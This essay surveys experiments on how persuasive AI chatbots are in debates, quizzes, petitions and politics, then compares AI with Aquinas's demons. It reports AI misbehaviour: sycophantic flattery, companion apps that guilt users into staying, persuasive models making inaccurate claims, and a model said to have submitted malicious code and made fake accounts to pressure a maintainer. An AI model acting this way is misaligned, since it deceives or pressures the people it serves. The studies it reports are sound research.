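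Whether AI is superhuman at persuasion depends on what "superhuman" means. It could mean more persuasive than a typical person, more persuasive than the best human persuaders, or so persuasive that almost nobody could resist. OpenAI's draft safety framework of December 2023 used the strongest meaning for its worst case, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Experiments have since shown that AI persuades better than typical people and, in typed conversations, better than experts, but none has shown anything close to irresistible persuasion.

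### Ordinary people and campaign ads

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

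When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that people would come to agree more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than with a human who had no such facts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the figure means that GPT-4 did better about 64 percent of the time (1.81 divided by 2.81) when the two weren't equally persuasive, not that 81 percent more people changed their minds. Without the facts, GPT-4 did slightly better than humans, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage, so it could probably persuade better than the experiment showed.

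In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. (Many people know this paper by the name of Schoenegger, whom an earlier version listed first.) Some participants took the quiz alone, some while chatting with a human persuader, and some while chatting with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They also paid the human persuaders when participants chose the answer they argued for.

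People followed Claude 67.5 percent of the time and human persuaders 59.9 percent. These figures include people who would have given the same answer anyway, so accuracy is a more useful measure. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right. With Claude, they got 82 percent right when it argued for the right answer and 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78 and 62 percent. Claude's arguments for wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the humans' did.

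A second model, the Chinese DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than humans overall, though it was better at misleading people. Claude's lead over humans was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question. Most of the decline came when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. People who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments followed it less often afterward, but they didn't become warier of human persuaders in the same way.

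Advertisements are a more practical comparison because political campaigns rely heavily on them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested two Claude models on 10,417 people and found them about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign ads. In the one experiment with a follow-up, the chatbot and the video each retained a little over half of their effect after five weeks.

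Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people. One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Chatbots raised the share of people in favor by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video by a human advocate. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, but even Grok did better than the video.

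People's views of election candidates may be harder to move. Lin and colleagues tested this before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already favored the chatbot's candidate, and had a larger effect on people who opposed that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale.

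A shift of that size would change few votes by itself, though it might matter in a close election. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Lin and colleagues tested no human persuaders, so they could compare their chatbots only with advertisements from earlier studies.

Results from these years vary a good deal. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to the context in which researchers tested the models. By the end of 2025 there was reasonable evidence that AI could be more persuasive than ordinary people, but much less evidence comparing it with experts.

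### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supplied that evidence. In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. They measured each effect against the ratings of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

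The researchers held a three-week tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. To help the debaters, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and gave them the chance to win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings and how much further the AI moved them.

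| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterward, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the debaters' improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The best result for any human was about 10 points, compared with about 14 for the AI.

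The AI normally replied in under a second with about 290 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

So the AI seems to have won because it could produce far more material in the same conversation. Message for message, it was no better than a well-prepared human, which suggests that it had no special insight into its listeners. Its advantage is still real, since no human can type 290 words in a second. But the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so a canvasser with a file of prepared answers might close some of the gap.

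In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, the AI and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. They raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

This is good evidence that AI is superhuman at persuading strangers in typed conversations. Altman's prediction looks right so far, at least for this kind of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that people trust friends and doctors in a way they don't trust strangers. People may also be more persuasive in person.

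### Ten more in a hundred

In these studies, a percentage point sometimes means one person in every 100 and sometimes means a shift in an average rating. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the first sense. It describes two experiments in which chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second, about 20 more people in every 100 signed after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one.

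Suppose the effect is smaller, and 40 of 100 people sign after a neutral conversation while 50 of 100 similar people sign after a persuasive one. The simplest explanation for the 10-point difference is that the AI won over 10 people and put nobody off. But the totals would be the same if it had won over 25 people and annoyed 15 others who would have signed after a neutral conversation.

The totals also don't show which people the AI won over. All 50 signers may say that the conversation convinced them, but if it put nobody off, 40 of them would have signed anyway, so the chance that the AI made the difference for a randomly chosen signer is one in five. To know for certain, researchers would have to see what the same person would have done without the conversation. Likewise, the totals for the 100 insulted people didn't show which quarrels were the 18 extra ones that demons caused.

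An average rating also doesn't show how many people changed their views. If the average rises by 10 points on a scale of 100, everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them may have moved by 50 and the rest not at all. Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with the experts includes one count of people who changed sides. Of those who opposed a policy at first, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. More than half of the opponents still didn't support the policy after talking to the most persuasive AI models anyone had tested this way.

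### How much personal data adds

Many people fear that AI will persuade them by using what companies know about them. The debate experiment with GPT-4 was too small to show that the six personal facts helped the model persuade people, though they may have helped a lot. The original paper said that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but in September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, estimate that the facts raised the odds of agreement by 49 percent, with a range of uncertainty from a 3 percent fall to a 128 percent rise.

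Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence from a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and tested three ways of using personal information. The simplest was to tell the model how the participant had rated the issue and why. The other two used this information, along with facts such as age, gender and party, to train the model or to choose among its possible replies.

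The researchers also tested several changes that did not depend on the listener. One was post-training, which is further training, after a model has learned to predict text, that shapes how it responds. In one version, they used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to build a second program, called a reward model, which predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

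| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A reward model to choose replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
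| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

Personal information helped, but less than anything else in the table, and none of the three methods added more than one point. The reward model made a small open-source model as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Someone with little money could therefore gain more by training a small model to persuade than by buying data about voters.

Other studies disagree about whether using personal data makes AI messages more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting, and cites one experiment in which messages that AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports no advantage from tailoring GPT-4's messages to people's demographic details.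 In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts, who produced that result, warn against reading too much into it and say they expect future experiments to find an advantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic one.

Knowing a few facts about a person probably adds little to a good general argument. A chatbot can also learn what matters to people from what they type, which may leave less for a profile to add. But these experiments used short surveys, while some companies hold years of people's searches and private messages. A model that knew about someone's debts, illness and divorce might find an argument that age and party don't suggest.

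Personal data may be more useful for choosing whom to approach. In the petition experiments, persuasion changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but the signatures it produced came mostly from people who already did. A campaign that wanted signatures could use profiles to find its supporters and give them all the same argument.

### More claims, more of them false

The 2025 experiments suggested that persuasion came mainly from facts. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the later contest with experts, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, both human and AI.

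This evidence is strong but indirect, because slowing the AI down changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims. One of the 2025 findings has also partly failed to replicate. In their 2026 study of seven models, Chen and colleagues gave some of them the same instruction to use facts and evidence. Overall the instruction made no difference, but it made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive. They compared instructions, not numbers of claims, so more claims may still persuade better even if telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably bring that benefit.

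Facts also seem to matter less when the aim is to make people act. In the petition experiments, instructing the AI to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. The best strategy for getting signatures combined all the others and raised signing by 24 points. There was no sign that the models and strategies that changed opinions most also got the most signatures.

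In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were 62 percent accurate when it was instructed to use facts and 78 percent accurate under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average was fewer than six claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

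The researchers tested whether lying makes a model more persuasive and found no evidence that it does. When they told a large open-source model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Models that try to make many claims probably run out of good ones and get more wrong.

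More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the contest with experts, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A developer who cared about accuracy could presumably train for it, but a campaign that measured only how many minds it changed would have little reason to.

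Listeners don't provide much of a check on false claims. In the same contest, people were about as likely to think that their partner had "lied or made things up" whether few or many of the partner's claims were false. They also felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. In the quiz, by contrast, people grew warier of Claude after rejecting one of its arguments, perhaps because they could be confident of some quiz answers, whereas few people know offhand what share of a government's budget goes to housing.

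Nature Asia reports that in all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for candidates on the political right made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. In a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai call this an "uncomfortable implication" of persuasion that depends on the information a model happens to have.

### Whether anyone would listen

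Skeptics accept most of these results but doubt that they matter much outside experiments. Researchers paid the participants to read what the AI wrote, while real campaigns have to compete for attention, and their advertisements usually have small effects. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They still thought chatbots were not yet a substantial threat, because it was much easier to show millions of people an advertisement than to get them into a conversation.

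This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Chatbots have become more persuasive since then, which should lower the cost per persuaded voter. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to pay to reach them. A company that wanted to influence them could change how its chatbot answers questions they were already asking. Still, people who ask a chatbot how to vote may be easier to persuade than people who don't, so the effect on a whole electorate is hard to predict.

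The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after they had talked to the AI or the human experts. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous than others when they received another £1.

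The two-point effect that remained months after a single 14-minute conversation is small, though larger than many people would expect. Its persistence also makes it less likely that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since that probably wouldn't have lasted for months. The more important question is what happens when people talk to the same AI every day, which none of these experiments tested over weeks or months. Repetition might keep the effect from fading or strengthen it, but it might also make people more suspicious, as it did in the quiz.

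People can also resist an AI they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded people less when they believed it was politically biased. Knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to protect people less. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a chatbot that called itself an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

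The skeptics are right that nobody has yet shown a large effect on a real election. None of these experiments measured how people voted, and signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus are small commitments. But most of the skeptics' reasons for doubt concern how often people will talk to persuasive AI, and that could change quickly even if the models don't improve.

### Flattery, companions and fake accounts

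Chatbots can influence people without being told to argue for anything. One way is through sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people and agree with them, which chatbots can pick up in training because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. That year Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more. Such a chatbot would probably tell the woman who met her old rival that her cutting remark was deserved.

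Companies that make companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, also from 2025, De Freitas and colleagues found that popular apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that they would miss something. These tactics kept people in the conversation longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics fit the definition of manipulation better than most of the experiments above, since making someone feel guilty about leaving doesn't give them a good reason to stay.

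In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test in July and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). The institute says no harm resulted.

### What the rules cover

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways. Companies that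 break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Most of the persuasion in these experiments would probably be legal. Giving someone 37 claims in 15 minutes isn't obviously a manipulative technique, even if some are wrong, and it would be hard to prove that a changed opinion about housing policy caused significant harm. A companion app that makes lonely people feel guilty for leaving seems closer to what the law forbids, but a regulator would still have to show that the harm was significant.

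AI companies have also written safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's 2023 draft listed persuasion as one of four main risks. OpenAI later rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticized that rating in 2025 because it relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were, which is a poor guide to whether a message changes anyone's mind.

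In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. It said it would deal with the problem through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. More than a year later, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI could out-persuade experts. Anthropic said in the October 2024 version of its policy that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but that it didn't yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it.

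Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. The framework now has a warning level for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. It will be hard to tell when a model has reached that level, because researchers can't ethically try to cause such harm, and a test in which people give away a few pence is weak evidence of what they would do with their savings.

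## Where the comparison between demons and AI holds and where it fails

Howard Kainz, the philosopher who accused Aquinas of contradicting himself about hidden angels, later saw many similarities between angels and computers. In *Certain Angelic Characteristics of Computers* (1993), he compared the speed and storage of his home computer with the instant, wide-ranging knowledge that medieval writers attributed to angels. He expanded the comparison in a conference paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Angelology*, a version of which appeared in a Catholic magazine in 2011. For example, he compared a new computer's preinstalled operating system to the intelligible species an angel has from the moment God creates it. He also noted that newer software can usually do everything older versions could, as higher angels can do everything lower ones can.

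Kainz also mentioned that angels can't see human thoughts directly and learn of them only from people's dispositions, movements and appetites. He named no counterpart to this limit in computers. One would have been hard to find in the 1990s, when few people expected a home computer to work out what its owner was thinking. In the 1993 article, he called medieval arguments about how good and evil angels manipulate the imagination "vacuous pursuits, perhaps." Those arguments now seem to be the most useful part of the theory for thinking about AI.

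In *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology*, Chua (2001) replied that no computer could close the gap. An angel sees a conclusion in its principle at a glance, while a computer works through steps, however fast it runs. Chua advised people who want to know things as angels do to seek the gifts of the Holy Spirit instead. He reads Aquinas correctly, and the point also applies to language models, which compute in steps too. But it has little bearing on what a machine can find out about someone. A program that takes four seconds to infer a woman's secret still learns what a demon would have guessed immediately.

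Haselager's *From Angels to Artificial Agents* (2024) compares humans with animals, angels and AI. Aquinas learned something about human reasoning by contrasting humans with angels, who know the truth without having to reason. Haselager suggests a similar contrast with AI, which in his view solves problems without understanding them. His examples are mostly mistakes by older systems. In 2020 he told a chatbot that he had lost control over his fingers, and it suggested looking for them on a hand. Current models seldom make such mistakes, but Haselager expected this improvement and thinks it doesn't affect his point. He may be right. The experiments on profiling and persuasion measure what a system achieves, so they don't settle whether it understands.

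### Losing control of what we believe

Dhananjay Jagannathan, a philosophy teacher who wrote about demons after his seminar read Aquinas on angels, denies that language models think. In Public Discourse, he argues that a mind needs an intellect that can grasp what things are and a will that sets its own goals, and that a language model has neither. He says a model's output is no more language than an echo in a cave is "the speech of rocks," because the model recombines what people have written.

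He also points out that Aquinas's angels don't really speak to people either. They imitate the sounds of speech so that people can grasp a thought, which makes their voices somewhat like chatbot text. On his view, the difference must be that the angel has a thought to convey.

In *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, Jagannathan uses demons' influence on the imagination as a model for how AI affects people's beliefs. He thinks smartphones, social media and AI have made people less able to tell what is true by separating them from their physical surroundings and from the people they used to learn from. He compares hostile spirits to technology companies that compete for attention and to masses of machine-made text assembled from human thoughts.

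This version of the comparison works even if AI doesn't think and nobody is plotting. But it leaves out much of what Aquinas says demons do. His demon studies one person, picks images to suit her and watches how she reacts. Bad search results affect everyone who searches, and nobody chose them for any one person. The persuasion experiments come closer, because in them one chatbot argued with one person and adjusted to the replies.

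Kuznetsov (2026), in *Divine Omniscience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI with God instead. He writes that AI's command of data resembles omniscience, and that companies' profiles "know us better than we know ourselves" but lack God's benevolence. The claim about profiles goes beyond the evidence. Researchers mostly judge a profile by how well it matches people's own answers, so most of their tests couldn't show that it knows people better than they know themselves. Profiles are often wrong even by that standard. An AI that has a great deal of data, makes mistakes and may lack benevolence seems more like one of Aquinas's demons than like God.

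### Whether demons use AI

In *The Artificial Intelligence Demon*, Driscoll (2026), a Catholic priest, considers the more literal question of whether AI is itself demonic or demons work through it. He answers that AI is a physical process, like electricity, and so isn't demonic in itself. He admits that demons can interfere with physical processes and could use AI to lead someone astray, but he sees no more reason to fear this than demonic control of electricity or the human voice. He worries more that people will imagine a chatbot knows and cares about them.

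Aquinas's principles support this answer, since he held that demons can move bodies. They also suggest that a demon would gain little from a chatbot, because it can already see what people type and stir their imagination without a screen. Nobody could establish from a conversation that a demon had interfered, just as Kramer could not establish it from a love affair. A likeness between demons and AI would hold even if there were no demons.

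### What the Vatican has said

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a long note on AI and human intelligence, draws on Aquinas repeatedly and is dated January 28, his feast day. It never mentions demons. Its closest passage warns about idols and cites the verse in Revelation where the image of a beast speaks.

The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* discusses similar dangers, but from people and companies rather than demons. It warns that a few powerful companies could use AI to manipulate consciences and the democratic process. AI can also infer patterns in a person's thinking from a small amount of information, and some data may touch on a person's inner life or even conscience. The note therefore treats privacy as a protection for people's freedom to make decisions "without undue control."

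They also repeat the old teaching that God probes the heart, but they don't add, as Aquinas did, that no one else can see into it. If they had thought this natural limit was enough protection, they would have had less reason to ask regulators to oversee surveillance.

In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Pope Leo XIV also calls for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who accept their responsibility. In an August address, he quoted this passage and said that legislation should protect users from exploitation and preserve their privacy (Vatican, 2026). On October 30 he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood might obscure human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026). He does not compare AI to a demon in any of these warnings.

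### Six points of comparison

Aquinas's account of demons contains at least six claims that have some counterpart in the research on AI.

| | Aquinas on demons | AI in late 2026 | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to thoughts | They can't see thoughts directly | Software works from records and, for a few volunteers, from brain activity | Yes, but the limit protects people less than it seems to |
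| Inference from signs | They notice bodily signs that people miss | Software infers a lot from text and little from faces | Partly |
| Prediction | They can only conjecture what a person will choose, though most people follow their passions | Profiles sort groups well and are often wrong about one person | Yes |
| Tests for weak points | They tempt people to find out which vice they are prone to | Chatbots can draw out personal facts, but these add little to persuasion | Weakly |
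| Images and passions | They stir both from inside the body | Chatbots reach people only through the senses, and persuade mostly with claims | Partly |
| Power over the will | They never move it by necessity | Chatbots change many minds and leave many others unchanged | Yes, but almost any result would match |

### Hidden thoughts and brain decoding

Brain decoding doesn't contradict Aquinas. He would presumably have classed blood flow in the brain with the pulse, as a very good sign of a person's state of mind. Even a decoder that picked up every silent word would miss how the person was using them, which he said depended on the will.

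Aquinas could give the same answer however good decoders became, so the hidden will offers people little protection in practice. An interrogator usually wants a name, a place or a password, and doesn't much care what attitude the prisoner takes toward it. If the prisoner can't help silently saying the name, a good enough decoder could give it to the interrogator without revealing the act of will behind it.

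Sometimes the secret is the attitude itself, such as whether the woman really forgives her old rival, but an observer could often work that out too by waiting to see how she treats him.

Practical limits have protected people so far. Decoders need a scanner or implanted electrodes, as well as a cooperative subject. The need for cooperation fits Aquinas's theory rather well, since the people who defeated a decoder did so by choosing what to think about.

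But people had to make an effort to keep their thoughts from the decoders. This fits Aquinas's remark in the *Summa* about the will shutting up its secrets better than it fits his later view that thoughts from the will are hidden automatically. A frightened or exhausted person might not keep up the effort for long. If decoders come to need less cooperation, people will have to rely mainly on the law to protect their thoughts.

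Aquinas's distinction could still help a court decide what decoded words prove. A judge who accepted it would treat the words as evidence of what someone was imagining, not as a confession. This rule seems sensible even if the will is in the brain, because anyone can imagine a crime without intending to commit it.

Most people will never lie in a scanner for this purpose, but many type their worries into a chatbot. Aquinas described speech between angels as choosing to direct a thought to another mind, and people who confide in a chatbot do much the same. Evagrius's monks had reason to hide their reactions from demons, whereas chatbot users mostly aren't hiding anything. This makes the chatbot more like Ignatius's confessor than his enemy, although a company may keep a record of what users type.

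### Signs, predictions and tests

Aquinas thought demons could tell an angry blush from an ashamed one, though an objector complained that a red face can mean several things. Whether or not the objection holds for demons, it holds for software, which is bad at telling such blushes apart. Software is much better at interpreting words, since people often write down what their faces leave unclear.

The comparison holds closely for prediction, but it would hold equally well for an insurance company, because anyone who predicts behavior from averages will do better with groups than with individuals. How people use the predictions is what matters in practice. In the earlier example, 76 of the 80 people without a settled habit of patience retaliated when insulted. An employer who refused to hire any of the 80 would be right about most of them but unfair to 4, and would have no way to identify those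 4. The Vatican warns against using people's past behavior to deny them the chance to change. Aquinas supplies a reason for this warning, since he holds that a habit inclines people without determining what they will do.

Aquinas also said that some of the demons' predictions come true because they are announcing what they themselves are about to do. Similarly, a shopping site can predict that a customer will buy a coat and then put the coat at the top of her page. If she buys it, the sale is weaker evidence that the site understood her than if the site hadn't promoted the coat.

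The comparison is weaker for temptation as a test, which Aquinas's demon uses to find a person's particular vice. A chatbot can draw people out with friendly questions and try a new argument when one fails. But so far, chatbots using arguments that work on most people seem to persuade nearly as well as those that also use information about the individual.

These experiments were about politics, however, where people may not have weak points of the kind Aquinas had in mind. They might have them when it comes to gambling or loneliness. An assistant that talked to someone every day for a year would also have far more chances to learn what moves them than a chatbot has in 14 minutes.

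### Images, passions and too many facts

Aquinas's demons have an advantage over any chatbot because they can produce an image inside a person's head by moving the body's spirits and humors. AI has to go through the eyes and ears, so a person can shut it out by closing the app. She has no similar way to shut out images that a demon produces in her imagination.

Jagannathan notes that, for Aquinas, a spirit can either shape matter into something others can also see or give one person a private vision. A conversation with a chatbot falls somewhere between the two. The words are on a screen, where anybody could read them, but usually only one person does. She can check them more easily than she could a vision if she shows them to somebody else, which is roughly what Ignatius advised.

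When demons work on the imagination, they can only recombine what a person has already seen, whereas an AI-generated fake video can show her a face and a room that are completely new to her. The same video can also be shown to a million other people. The Vatican warns that such fakes may lead people to question everything they see and hear. Fakes would then harm even people who never believed one, because genuine recordings would lose their value as evidence.

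AI can arouse passions too, as companion apps do when they make people feel guilty about leaving. But in the political experiments, the strongest chatbots mainly made large numbers of factual claims. This is closer to how Aquinas's demons mislead the intellect, by changing the material a person has to judge. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check them all, and may give in because she has no answer. People who expect AI to manipulate mostly through fear and desire may therefore overlook this kind of persuasion, at least in politics.

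### Never by necessity

The experiments are consistent with Aquinas's principle that persuasion doesn't move the will by necessity, since many people kept their opinions after talking to the most persuasive AI. But as the example of the insulted people showed, the principle would also hold if persuasion succeeded 98 times in 100.

This offers some reassurance to the woman with the cutting remark in mind, because it means there is some point in trying to resist, but it offers much less to a government. Suppose a million people are about to vote on a new law, with 510,000 against it and 490,000 in favor. If a chatbot that argues for the law talks to one in ten of the opponents, and a quarter of those change their votes, 12,750 votes move and the law passes by 502,750 to 497,250.

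In this example the chatbot forced nobody, and three-quarters of the opponents it talked to resisted it. It still changed the result. (No experiment has yet measured votes, and a quarter may be far too many, but a closer vote would need fewer.)

Aquinas was asking whether a tempted person is to blame, so it mattered whether she could have refused. A regulator of persuasive chatbots needs to know how many people they influence and what those people do as a result, and Aquinas's principle that a tempted person can refuse doesn't help with either question. A company could even use the principle misleadingly, to argue that it did nothing wrong because its users were free to disagree. Aquinas would not have accepted this defense from a demon, because he held that demons do wrong by tempting people who are free to refuse.

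### Malice and training

Aquinas's demons tempt people out of malice and envy, and they will never change their minds. A language model's behavior comes largely from its training, and perhaps the most hopeful difference from demons is that its owner can retrain or withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Training can also cause harm that nobody wanted. Chatbots that learned from people's high ratings of agreeable answers may prolong quarrels, though the raters did not intend this. The Vatican maintains that AI systems ultimately pursue goals set by humans, but concedes that human control may weaken as the systems get better at learning independently. When a model in the British test made fake accounts to pressure a programmer, people seem to have chosen its task but not its method. Neither a demon's malice nor an owner's aims would fully explain what it did.

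Demons and language models also get their knowledge differently. The demons' inborn knowledge of nature contains no mistakes, whereas language models learn from what people have written, including their mistakes. A model that infers from technical questions that a user is male is repeating a common human assumption. People can also sometimes withhold or delete the records that a company would use to profile them, but nobody could have kept a demon from receiving its species.

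### Permission and law

Privacy laws resemble Scotus's theory more than Aquinas's. Scotus thought a demon could see thoughts if God didn't withhold them. The European Union likewise bars most employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, although companies can buy software that attempts it.

A divine prohibition can't fail, but a company can break the law without anyone noticing. Believers can trust that God has some good purpose in the temptations he permits, whereas a gap in a statute may exist only because nobody noticed it or because a company lobbied for it. However, people can change a human law that fails to protect them.

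### Persuading people of what is true

Aquinas thought that demons could help people understand things better but don't want to. AI has no such fixed preference. Depending on its instructions, the same system could help people as a good angel would or mislead them as a demon would. The same chatbot made people worse at a quiz when it argued for wrong answers and better when it argued for right ones.

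Aquinas would probably have asked how the people in the quiz reached the right answers. Someone who accepts a true answer because a chatbot argued fluently hasn't become a better judge and may accept a false one next time. The Vatican has a similar worry about schools, where many AI systems merely provide answers instead of prompting students to find them. A chatbot that taught people how to check a claim would do more good. A demon wouldn't teach them this because it would make them harder to deceive.

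### Who is to blame

Comparing AI with demons may excuse people too easily from responsibility for what AI does. In Public Discourse, Jagannathan warns that people easily mistake the intelligence needed to use a tool for intelligence in the tool, especially when they can't see how it works. He wants the public to see AI clearly so that they can hold its makers to account. Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI but was giving his own opinion, insists in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that developers must not use the "black box" complexity of what they build as an excuse. The Vatican quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who considered it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine."

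None of them criticizes the comparison with demons, and Jagannathan makes it himself, but their argument applies to it. A demon is convenient to blame because no human built it and no court can fine it. If people think of a chatbot as a demon, the company that trained it may seem less responsible for what it does. Kramer's hunt for witches shows how badly such reasoning can go, since he began with demons and ended by blaming a man's mistress. It is unknown whether people who hear the comparison today blame companies less, but a survey could test this.

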